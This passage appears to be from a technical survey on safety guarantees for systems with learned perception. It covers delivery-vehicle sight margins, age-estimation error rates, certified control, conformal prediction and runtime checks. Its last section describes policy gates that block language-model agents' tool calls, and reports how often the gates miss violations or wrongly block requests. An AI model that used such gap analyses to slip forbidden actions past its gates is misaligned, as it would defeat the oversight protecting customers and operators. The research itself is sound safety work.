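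The position of the sensor also matters. If the camera were on the roof, 2 metres behind the bumper, and the gap were 1 metre, the vehicle would cross the line before it could see the far corner. It could not satisfy the rule there, however slowly it drove, so it would have to wait for the van to leave or take another route.

These speeds account only for people already in the crossing. At 8.5 km/h the vehicle needs about three quarters of a second to reach the line from the point where the corner appears, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers 2.2 metres in that time. A strict guarantee would also need an empty strip of pavement that wide, which a busy street may never provide. In practice, designers have to assume some limit on how suddenly people run into the road, and the guarantee holds only if people stay within that limit.

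The braking rate is also an assumption, and a small shortfall has a large effect. With the 5-metre gap, the vehicle drives at 26 km/h. If the road is damp and the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, it crosses the line at about 12 km/h. A braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so having slightly too little room to stop leaves it with much of its speed. This is still better than ignoring the van and driving at 40 km/h, in which case the vehicle would cover almost two thirds of the sight distance before its brakes acted.

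The method also relies on perception for one task, recognising empty space. If the vehicle wrongly marks the hidden corner as seen and clear, it won't slow down.

### The price of a margin: serving drinks by face

The party robot from the work on restraining bolts must never serve alcohol to a minor, and its designers suggested that a face-analysis service could supply the guests' ages. Such a service estimates age in years, so it is easy to add a margin, for example by having the robot serve alcohol only to people who look at least 25. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this "challenge age" has become standard where the legal limit is 18. The seven-year margin is an error bound. If no estimate were ever more than seven years too high, the robot would never serve alcohol to a minor.

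The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial age estimators on about eleven million official photographs. Its report, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, gives results for four challenge ages, here for the August 2025 update and for products from two companies, Regula and Yoti:

| Challenge age | Minors accepted, Regula | Minors accepted, Yoti | Adults challenged, Regula | Adults challenged, Yoti |
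|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% | 21.6% |

A higher challenge age lets fewer minors through and stops more adults. In a shop, an adult who looks too young can show an identity card and get served, but a robot that can't check documents has to refuse that adult.

The averages make the trade-off look better than it would be at most parties. The average for minors covers ages 13 to 17, with less weight on the youngest. The average for adults gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so it includes many older people, whom few estimators mistake for teenagers. Hanaoka and colleagues also report results by age. With Regula's product and a challenge age of 25, 2.4% of seventeen-year-olds pass and 88% of twenty-year-olds fail.

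At a student party with ten guests aged 17 and ninety aged 20, a robot using a challenge age of 25 would refuse about 79 of the adults. It would still have a 22% chance of serving at least one minor, if the errors are independent and it looks at each guest once. Raising the challenge age to 28 would lower that chance to about 5%, but the robot would then refuse 87 of the 90 adults, so it would be simpler to serve no alcohol, which requires no camera.

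The error also depends on who the guest is. Among seventeen-year-olds born in East Africa, Regula's product accepted 7% of the women and 0.3% of the men at a challenge age of 25, and it accepted practically none of the men born in Eastern Europe. A single error bound for everyone would have to cover the group with the highest error. The photographs were well lit and taken in immigration offices. Estimates were generally less accurate on webcam pictures from border crossings, and a party is probably darker than an immigration office or a border crossing.

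The 2.4% applies to only one attempt, and a guest can try again. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the estimators on a one-minute video of a single man and found that the estimates changed considerably as he talked, smiled, frowned or took off his glasses. A seventeen-year-old whom the robot refuses could come back five minutes later with a different expression and get a different estimate.

NIST has since updated its results, most recently in July 2026 according to Rijo. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports a lowest false positive rate of 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0, at a challenge age of 25 in the May 2026 update. If that refers to seventeen-year-olds, it is close to the 1.9% that the best product achieved in August 2025, so the last few errors seem hard to eliminate.

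When the age estimate for a minor is off by more than the seven-year bound, the robot serves the drink and its log records the decision as correct. This failure has no milder form comparable to stopping slightly past the line, so the margin makes it rarer but not less severe.

### Certified control

A margin still requires the whole perception module to be right to within some tolerance. Another approach reduces the amount of software that has to be right. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that an ordinary monitor for a self-driving car can't meet three goals at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when there is real danger, and preventing accidents across a wide range of typical conditions. In snow, for example, a lidar picks up reflections from the flakes. A simple monitor would either brake for them or use a crude filter that might also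 remove a real obstacle. A monitor that could distinguish snowflakes from obstacles would be too complicated to verify.

Their solution relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The main system, with all its trained networks, finds the answer. To keep driving, it must give the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to present but can't invent any. If the certificate fails the check, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

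A lidar certificate for an empty road works as follows. A laser pulse that comes back from a point 40 metres away is physical evidence that nothing blocked the straight line to that point. The main system discards the points that it takes to be snow and submits the rest. The monitor then makes three checks:

1. Every point is at least as far away as the vehicle's stopping distance.
2. The points reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from the bottom of the required area to the top.
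3. No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a fixed limit.

If all three hold, any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps must be further away than the stopping distance, because a closer one would have blocked at least one pulse. Jackson and colleagues checked this argument with an automated solver for up to 100 points and proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks.

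The test used a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear behind the confetti. The main system was then altered to wrongly discard reflections from the cables, which left gaps in the certificate. The monitor rejected it, so the mistake led to a stop instead of a collision.

The monitor had 32 lines of code and the main system had 2,162, nearly 70 times as many. Most of the 2,162 lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 were written to produce certificates, so the ratio depends on which lines are counted. If the main system included a large neural network, the difference would be far greater by any count.

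This method comes closer than the others to removing the classifier from the guarantee. The monitor's conclusion about the road holds whatever the main system misclassifies. But the guarantee still depends on the sensors, brakes and low-level controls working, and on the stopping distance being right for the road surface. It also depends on knowing where the lane is, for which Jackson and colleagues designed other certificates that they had not yet verified. If the lidar itself gave a false distant reading, perhaps after a reflection off a shop window, that reading would still carry a valid signature.

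The size of the gaps between the lidar's beams also limits this method, and serves as its error bound. If the rows of beams are 2 degrees apart, they are 70 centimetres apart at 20 metres. A standing child is taller than that, but a person who has fallen over in the crossing might lie entirely between two rows. The certificate would still be valid, and the monitor would let the vehicle go. Tall but very thin objects and slanting ones can be missed in the same way.

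A certificate can also fail when the road is safe, because of thick snow or a bug in the main system. The vehicle then brakes unnecessarily. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this becomes a problem when the intervention is risky, as hard braking is on a fast road.

The method suits the crossing because simple geometry can prove that the space ahead is empty. It would not help the vehicle tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and laser points cannot prove that a guest is 18. For the party robot, the nearest thing to a certificate is a digital identity card signed by a government. The robot would only have to check the signature and confirm that the card belongs to the guest, but confirming that would again require a camera and a classifier.

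### Guards that need perception of their own

Bloomfield and Rushby ask more generally when a simple, trustworthy program can monitor a complicated one. They call such a program a guard, and separate guards that engineers can verify by conventional means from guards that themselves rely on machine learning. A conventional guard can check that a drone stays inside a block of airspace, because ordinary navigation equipment can establish the drone's position. If that equipment is wrong, the drone may leave the block, but engineers understand how such equipment fails.

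A guard for a self-driving car needs information about where the other road users are, what the signs mean and how the road is laid out. That information normally comes from learned perception, and, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". The shield for the delivery vehicle has the same dependence on learned perception.

Automatic emergency braking is a partial solution, since a guard can do it with simple, conventional software. However, it deals mainly with collisions straight ahead, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted accidents into 37 categories. It also acts late and abruptly. A guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently, but nobody would know how to verify it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as "torn" between the two kinds of guard.

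The choice matters because a guard that engineers understand needs far less testing. If a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for as long again. If conventional engineering justifies strong confidence, say 95%, that the system has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it will probably run for another ten times as long. They doubt that learned components can justify such confidence, because it depends on knowing why the system works.

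They suggest combining the options in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A main system drives the car, a separate safety system that also uses machine learning corrects most of its mistakes, and a simple emergency brake is the last resort. If the safety system works well, the brake will rarely have to act, so a crude one is tolerable. But the first two layers may fail at the same time, and in some designs they even use the same picture of the street. If that picture leaves out the pedestrian, neither layer reacts, and only the emergency brake can still stop the car.

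Certified control partly avoids this difficulty by addressing a narrower question with a lidar monitor that uses no machine learning and builds no model of the street that could be wrong. A guard might also depend on whether a lane is closed, whether a light is red or what a police officer's gesture means, and it is hard to see what evidence a 32-line program could check for these facts.

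## Guarantees built on measured error rates

Margins suit distances better than labels such as *ped*. For labels, engineers can instead accept that some will be wrong, measure how often, and calculate how likely the vehicle is to obey its rule anyway. The guarantee becomes:

*If the perception module errs in use as it did in testing, and if the model of the surroundings is right, then a run satisfies the rule with at least the calculated probability.*

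Unlike the perfect-label theorem, this applies to an imperfect classifier, although the probability may not be good enough.

### From a table of errors to a probability

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gave each label to each true category. Dividing each count by the size of its true category gives a probability, such as a 2% chance of the label "clear" when someone is in the crossing. These probabilities can replace the camera and the classifier in a model of the vehicle. The model is then a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. The chance of breaking a temporal rule is the total probability of the paths that break it, and programs called probabilistic model checkers can calculate this total for very large chains.

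This example is a chain small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a pedestrian is in the crossing, and an approaching vehicle's classifier labels the crossing "occupied" or "clear" at 30, 20 and 10 metres. The vehicle has three speeds, crawling, slow and fast, and starts at slow. At 30 and 20 metres, "occupied" lowers its speed by one level (a crawling vehicle keeps crawling) and "clear" raises it by one. At 10 metres, "occupied" makes the vehicle stop, unless it is driving fast and so can't stop before the line.

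| | Chance of a miss | Crawling | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After the label at 30 metres | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| After the label at 20 metres | 10% | 63% | 34% | 3% |

If the chance of a miss at 10 metres is 2%, the vehicle stops with probability

0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.951

and breaks the rule on 4.9% of its approaches to an occupied crossing. Even a perfect label at 10 metres would leave 3%, because the vehicle sometimes arrives too fast. Halving the miss rate at 30 metres would help more than halving it at 10, which is hard to guess from the matrix alone.

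The calculation treats the three labels as independent. Suppose instead that some pedestrians are hard to detect from anywhere, so the classifier misses 2% of all pedestrians at all three points, another 8% at 30 and 20 metres, and another 20% only at 30. The miss rates are still 30%, 10% and 2%, but the vehicle arrives too fast in 10% of cases, so it breaks the rule twice as often. Both situations produce the same confusion matrices, so an engineer can't tell from them which figure is right.

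The 4.9% applies only to occupied crossings. If one crossing in 1,000 is occupied, the vehicle breaks its rule on about one approach in 20,000. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to accidents. An accident requires a hazard on the road and a simultaneous failure in the car, so a perception system's failure rate can be higher than the target accident rate. Using recordings of German motorways, the researchers counted a hazard whenever two cars could collide within 5 seconds, and estimated that hazards last about 4 seconds on average.

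Popov and colleagues assume that the hazards a car overlooks last about as long as the ones it detects, but they concede that overlooked hazards may be of a different kind. The same doubt applies to the crossing. If pedestrians are out mostly at dusk, when the classifier is at its worst, multiplying two all-day averages gives too low a figure.

### Confusion matrices for pedestrians

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) works out the method for a car on a road of 65 cells. The car must stop just before a crossing point if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. In the example matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian as "pedestrian" 10 times in 15, as "other object" twice and as "empty" three times. The label "empty" makes the car speed up.

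A car that starts at ten cells per step has just enough road to stop. None of its first nine labels may be "empty", and the tenth must be "pedestrian":

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

(The paper prints 0.895, apparently with a misplaced decimal point.) A car limited to one cell per step can stop immediately, so only its last label matters and it succeeds about 67% of the time. The same classifier therefore leads to a success rate of 9% or 67%, depending on the car's speed.

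Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms. Fewer misses made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop unnecessarily. Because their specification forbids both mistakes, no setting that minimised only one of them was best for the specification as a whole.

In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) later measured a real detector, YOLOv3, on street scenes from a public driving dataset. They made a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%. They also counted by proposition, because the car has to stop whether there is one pedestrian or five. By that count, the detector reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained at least one, or 27%.

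With these matrices, the modelled car met its specification about 20% of the time at a maximum speed of one cell per step, and less often at higher speeds. Using separate matrices for different distances roughly doubled the probability of meeting the specification at low speeds, compared with using a single matrix for all distances. In a further test with randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 when the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

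The 20% does not fairly represent a modern vehicle. The detector was old even then, used a single camera and had not trained on this dataset. The study also had no tracking, which would let a car keep a record of a pedestrian it detected a moment ago. On the other hand, Badithela and colleagues left out detections that matched no labelled object. Their matrices therefore include no pedestrians falsely detected in empty scenes, so the study overstates how well the car avoids needless stops.

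### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must always stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

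On 11,108 test images, the network identified the correct heading (left, straight or right) only 70% of the time. Many of these mistakes do little harm because the next image gives the controller a chance to correct them. The published probabilities imply that an aircraft starting straight on the centre line has about a 1.0% chance of turning too far within two control steps. Nearly all of this risk comes from one sequence, in which the network first mistakes "straight" for "left", so the controller turns right. The network then mistakes "right" for "left", and the controller turns right again.

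Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images the network receives stays the same over time, and that the test images are independent draws from it. Snow on the taxiway would violate the first assumption if the test images were all from summer.

### Uncertainty in the matrix itself

The 20% detection rate from 152 pedestrians is itself only an estimate. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 28%, and a model that uses exactly 20% ignores this. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability with a range:

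1. Divide the distances into bands and count the detections in each one.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each band. For 95% confidence in 20 bands together, each interval needs 99.75%, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection rate within the band, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

A model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of obeying the rule that any values in these ranges allow.

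Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. To build the model, they drove at a steady speed towards a stationary car 500 times and collected 181,000 labelled images. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting at 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the obstacle, and it crashed 330 times. Their calculated range was consistent with this crash rate at every band width they tried. A model built from plain estimates, as in the pedestrian study, was wrong at every width.

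This result supports the verification method but shows that the brakes perform very poorly. The method has limitations, though. Its range becomes very wide when the bands are wide, and the proof assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection rate changes within a band. The 181,000 images also came from 500 runs, so they carry less information than 181,000 independent images would. The intervals may therefore be too narrow, although this did no visible harm in the test.

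Using a separate matrix for each distance also gives some protection against the agent's own influence on error rates. A vehicle that changes how it drives may spend more time at some distances, but its miss rate at 20 metres stays the same, provided that only distance affects the classifier's accuracy. But if the vehicle learns to approach with the sun behind the pedestrian, its miss rate at 20 metres does change. Engineers could add angle and light to the model, but ten distances, ten angles and ten levels of light make 1,000 combinations, each of which needs its own data.

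### Conformal prediction

Another method works on the labels and needs no model of how the vehicle moves. Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and the set contains the true one with a probability that the engineer chooses. It works with any classifier. To allow an error rate of ε:

1. Collect n labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on, called the calibration cases.
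2. Give each one a score for how badly the classifier did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, output every label whose score would be q or less.

The coverage statement is then

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − ε

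Suppose an engineer wants 99% coverage and has 999 calibration cases, so k is 990. If the 990th score is 0.93, the set includes every label the classifier gives a probability of at least 7%. When the classifier gives "occupied" a probability of 3%, the set is {clear} and the vehicle may enter. At 10%, the set is {clear, occupied}, and the vehicle waits because the set doesn't rule out a pedestrian. At 96%, the set is {occupied}.

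The proof ranks the new case's score with the other 999. If the new score is equally likely to take each of the 1,000 places, it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, and in that case the set contains the true label. This argument doesn't require a good classifier, but a bad one produces {clear, occupied} more often, so the vehicle spends more time waiting.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of cases doesn't depend on their order. Independent approaches to crossings in the same town, in the same mix of weather, meet this requirement, but calibrating in June and driving in January violates it. Treating successive frames of one approach as separate cases also violates it, because those frames resemble each other more than they resemble frames from other approaches. It is safer to count the whole approach as one case and give it the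 score of its worst frame.

### Coverage is an average

The 99% is an average over all approaches, and most crossings are empty. If only one approach in 200 has a pedestrian, a system that always outputs {clear} meets the target while missing every pedestrian, much like the classifier that always answered "no child" at the parked van.

Calibrating only on occupied crossings removes this problem, since the sets must include "occupied" for 99% of pedestrians. But that 99% is again an average over all pedestrians. If 1% of them use wheelchairs, the sets could leave out "occupied" for every wheelchair user and still meet the target. Engineers can calibrate separately for wheelchair users, children, night and rain, as long as they have thought of the group and collected enough examples. Guaranteeing a 1% error rate requires at least 99 examples per group, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer,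 the position k falls beyond the end of the list, and the set must contain every label to keep the guarantee.

*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) warns that methods with strong average performance can still fail catastrophically in rare, safety-critical cases. It proposes learning a score that depends on context, so that the prediction sets shrink in easy scenes and grow in hard ones. This should spread the errors more sensibly, but the formal guarantee still holds only on average, so a 99% guarantee does not apply to a pedestrian at a particular crossing.

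The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases and a target error rate of 1%, the finished system's error rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, depending on which cases the engineer happened to collect. A stricter threshold can allow for this variation.

### A robot in rooms full of chairs

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to get a four-legged robot across unfamiliar rooms without hitting the furniture. An existing detector draws boxes around the chairs, and a planner steers the robot around them. If the boxes are too small, the robot may walk into a chair.

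Dixit and colleagues treat a whole room as one case when they measure how much to enlarge the boxes. A room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every chair from every viewpoint. If they measured the errors only along the robot's recorded paths, the measurements would no longer apply once the boxes were enlarged, because larger boxes make the robot take other paths and see the chairs from other positions. The score already takes the worst viewpoint, so it holds whichever path the robot takes. The method also allows errors to be correlated from one frame to the next, because each room counts only once.

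Enlarged boxes could leave the robot with nowhere to go. But if the boxes are valid from every viewpoint, any spot outside them in even one view must be free. The robot therefore needs to avoid only the region where the boxes from all its views so far overlap, and that region shrinks quickly as the robot walks.

The researchers calibrated on about 400 rooms and set the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. They then tested the robot in 100 new simulated rooms, using several limits on the share of rooms in which it could mistake part of a chair for free space. The robot stayed below every limit, while a version calibrated on the average viewpoint instead of the worst one exceeded them all. They also ran the real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. Across the experiments, their method improved safety by up to 40% over the alternatives, and the robot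 completed its task only modestly less often.

At that confidence, 400 calibration rooms cannot guarantee an error rate below about 1.1%, however well the detector performs. Guaranteeing an error rate of one room in a million would take about 4.6 million calibration rooms. The new rooms must also come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, and nothing in them may move. The theory refers to "every viewpoint", but in practice this means a fixed sample of positions, which the planner also uses to build its paths.

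For the delivery vehicle, one case would be a whole crossing, viewed from every position on the approach. That is feasible for parked vans and bollards but harder for pedestrians, because they move while the vehicle does, partly in response to it.

### Checks during operation

These probabilities apply only to inputs that resemble the test data. A runtime check looks for inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong and makes the system abstain or fall back on something simpler, such as taking another picture, slowing down or calling a person.

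The taxiing aircraft had such a check. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of images to find patterns in the network's internal values that were associated with large errors. While the aircraft is moving, the system discards any image that produces one of these patterns and takes a new image. After ten rejections in a row, it goes to a safe state.

The check rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images, and the network's accuracy on headings rose from 70% to 76% on the rest. According to the published counts, the check caught 1,143 of the network's 3,333 wrong headings and missed the other 66%. It also rejected 840 images on which the heading was right. This comparison is a little unfair, because the check was meant to detect errors of more than 5 degrees or 1 metre, which don't always change the category. Despite the missed errors, the chance of turning too far within two steps fell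 from about 1.0% to 0.4%. Turning that far takes two mistakes, so a check that catches only some of them can still be useful.

The check rejects 18% of images. If rejections were independent, ten in a row, which would make the aircraft stop, would happen about three times in 100 million. But a low sun or a dirty lens affects consecutive images, so the aircraft would stop far more often. Stopping is probably right in those conditions, but an airport would want to know how often it would happen.

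Conformal prediction can set the threshold for an alarm, and the examples used for calibration determine which kind of error it limits. Calibrating on ordinary data limits false alarms. An engineer can ensure that the alarm goes off on at most 5% of normal approaches, but this doesn't show how many dangerous ones it catches. Calibrating on unsafe examples instead limits how many dangerous approaches the alarm misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes earlier work of both kinds.

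Limiting misses takes little data. Suppose a company has recordings of 19 near-accidents, and a program gives each a danger score. An alarm goes off whenever a new situation scores at least as high as the lowest of the 19. If the next near-accident is exchangeable with them, the chance that it scores below all 19 and the alarm misses it is at most 1 in 20. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses conformal prediction for this kind of early warning.

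The rate of false alarms, though, has no guaranteed limit. If the program rates one of the 19 recordings as perfectly ordinary, the alarm will go off nearly all the time. The 5% also applies only to near-accidents of the kinds already recorded. For new kinds, the alarm depends on novelty detection, which can fail for reasons that adding more examples of familiar kinds does not fix.

A fallback also has to work when the check triggers it. The emergency braking system in the simulator braked only when its detector reported the obstacle, so it would not help if the detector missed the obstacle.

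### When use differs from testing

Exchangeability can fail because the world changes on its own or because the vehicle changes it. Researchers have been developing methods that weaken this assumption since at least 2019, but each method relies on a different assumption instead.

One approach is to allow for a limited difference between testing and use. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction to plan safely among other moving agents when their behaviour differs from the recordings. In the simplest version of this approach, if no event is more than half a percentage point more or less likely in use than in testing, sets calibrated for 99.5% coverage still cover at least 99%. However, somebody still has to justify the half-point limit. For a target of one error in a million, the permitted difference would have to be smaller than one in a million, and it is hard to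 imagine what evidence could establish that.

The vehicle's own influence on pedestrians is harder to account for, because it has no fixed size. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular dependency. Suppose the delivery vehicle predicts where pedestrians will walk and keeps an extra 80 centimetres away, a margin calibrated on recordings. The margin makes it drive more cautiously, so pedestrians step out in front of it more readily, and the recordings no longer match their behaviour. Recalibrating on new recordings changes the margin, which changes the driving again.

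Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly and give conditions under which the process converges. For example, if each round changes the margin by half as much as the one before, 80 centimetres might become 100, then 110, and approach 120. But the margin can be wrong until the process converges. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes convergence from coverage after each update. It aims for coverage after each update, the stronger guarantee, by limiting how much an update can change the scores. If a change in driving can alter any prediction error by at most 10 centimetres, adding 10 centimetres to the margin is enough. Experiments are needed to check whether that limit holds for real pedestrians.

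When engineers know how the policy has changed, they can instead reweight the calibration data, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does to account for the choice of policy. If the new policy gets into some situation twice as often as the old one, recordings of that situation count double. Reweighting can't cover a situation that the old policy never reached, such as an angle of approach that the vehicle learned during training, because there are no recordings of it to reweight.

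Other methods adjust the threshold while the vehicle drives, raising it after errors and lowering it otherwise. These methods need much weaker assumptions about the data, but they guarantee only the long-run average error rate. An average of 1% allows 36 seconds of continuous error in every hour. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) argues that such methods need a long warm-up among real people before their guarantee becomes meaningful. Its method instead simulates how people would react to each plan, so it relies on the simulator being accurate.

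Adjusting the threshold also requires detecting the vehicle's errors. A forecast of where a pedestrian will be in one second is easy to check against the pedestrian's observed position a second later. But if the sensors never detected the pedestrian, the vehicle records no error and leaves the threshold unchanged.

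## Rules for language-model agents: conditions that can be read and conditions that must be judged

A vehicle has to infer the state of a street from light and radio echoes, but an agent that works inside a computer can often look up the facts it needs. Many companies now let language models act through tools, which are programs that pay refunds, change bookings or send messages. Before a tool runs, a separate program called a gate can inspect the request and block it. A gate is a kind of shield, and some of its labels can be perfect because the facts they depend on can be looked up.

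Suppose a model calls the payment tool to refund $150, and the gate has to check that the amount is at most $200. The gate reads the same number that the payment system will use, so its label can be wrong only if a programmer has made a mistake, such as confusing dollars with cents, which testing or proof can find. Distribution shift isn't a problem either, because the comparison works just as well for amounts that nobody has tested.

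### A refund policy with four conditions

Suppose the delivery company has an agent that refunds customers for lost parcels. The rule is

G (*refund* → (*same_card* ∧ (*large* → *approved*) ∧ *undelivered* ∧ *agreed*))

In words, whenever the agent issues a refund, four conditions must hold:

| Condition | What the gate checks | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The money goes to the card that paid | Whether two card numbers are equal | A programming mistake |
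| A manager has approved any refund above $200 | The amount, and an approval entry for this refund | A programming mistake |
| The parcel never arrived | Whether the tracking record contains a delivery scan | A driver scanned the wrong parcel or forgot to scan |
| The customer has agreed to the amount | A language model's reading of the conversation | The model misreads it, or people disagree about what counts as agreement |

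The formula is equivalent to four separate rules, so the company can have a different guarantee for each. If every refund passes through the gate and the gate's code is correct, no refund in any run goes to the wrong card. The gate can also guarantee that it never allows a refund when the tracking record shows a delivery, but it can't guarantee that the record is right about whether the parcel arrived. For the customer's agreement, the company can only measure how often the model is wrong, as with a pedestrian detector, but these errors don't weaken the guarantee about the card.

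For *undelivered* and *agreed*, only false positives can lead the agent to break the rule. If the model misses an agreement, the customer just has to wait.

### Gates that read the database

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates of this kind on a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. Each gate was a short program that compared the request with the database. Four gates raised a small model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden change usually makes the task fail. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation, and the gate reads the real time from the database. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most 1 of 16.

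Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked request with the benchmark's correct solution, for these four gates and one they had rejected:

| Subject of the gate's rule | Requests blocked | Blocked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| Reading a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic-economy tickets | 18 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

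All five gates read exact data, so the baggage gate's 40 mistakes probably came from how the policy was written as code. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system of executable rules, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The audit covers only blocked requests, so it doesn't measure how often the gates missed violations.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured both kinds of error. They used a language model to turn written policies into rules, then enforced the rules with a gate that contains no model. The gate uses only facts from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from the agent's claims. On the same airline benchmark, the share of executed changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% (3 of 116). On a similar retail benchmark, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9% (40 of 582).

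These figures come from a separate, handwritten set of rules, so they cover only the clauses in that set. Nearly all the remaining violations came from gaps in the compiled rules, not from misread facts. For example, 21 of the 40 retail violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

The gate also refused some legitimate requests. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows a change of cabin, and the compiled rule blocked both. The label "basic economy" was right, but the rule was too broad. The handwritten rules had the same mistake, so the two sets agreed on all 228 airline requests that the compiled rules would have refused. Comparing them therefore could not reveal the error.

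Some rules failed more obviously. A retail clause about verifying a customer's identity became a rule that blocked every tool until verification was complete, including the tools that perform the verification. When Yu and colleagues switched off their automatic checks for such faults, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work at all.

*interwhen* (2026) adds a mathematical proof. In its example, a refund must go back to the source of the payment. A language model writes a formal specification of the rule, a program to check the rule, and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. But the model also wrote the specification, so the proof can't establish that the specification matches what the policy's author meant.

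### Records that are false, missing or out of date

Some records determine the facts they describe. A ticket is basic economy because the airline's booking system lists it that way. But a tracking record describes what happened on a doorstep. If it is wrong for one parcel in 500, the label *undelivered* is wrong at the same rate, however well the gate reads the record.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give an example in which the missing fact is who may read a file. A user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The human resources department has temporarily left a file called "Team Reference Sheet" there, which contains confidential guidance on pay. A gate that checks only the folder will identify it correctly but still allow the confidential file to be shared.

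Wu and Gong's system, Sentinel, keeps a separate record of people, files and projects, including who may see what. Before each action, it works out what would change and tests the result against seven rules. Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel never allows a forbidden action or blocks a permitted one if its records are complete and its rules capture the policy exactly.

The test of Sentinel used 599 runs by five models, which human reviewers had labelled. Although the records were complete by design, Sentinel missed 37 of 304 violations (12%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 295 safe runs. The misses came partly from situations that the rules did not cover and partly from unexpected behaviour by the agents. In ten of the misses, Sentinel responded with a request for clarification, which did not count as blocking the action. A simple filter that searched the visible text for clues such as sums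 of money or the word "salary" missed 60% of the violations.

Wu and Gong then deleted records at random. With 90% of the records left, Sentinel caught an average of 86.8% of the violations it could catch with full records, and 65% in the worst of 50 trials. With half the records left, it caught about half of those violations. It raised no false alarms at any level, but the experiments only removed information. A false record can cause both missed violations and false alarms. If the system still lists a returning employee as having left, it will block legitimate messages to that person.

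A rule's wording determines what happens when a record is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish preconditions, which block an action until a fact is established, from prohibitions, which block it only when a fact is present. If the approval entry for a $300 refund is missing, the precondition "a manager has approved" makes the agent wait. A prohibition such as "no refund if a manager has objected" would let the refund through if the objection were missing from the database.

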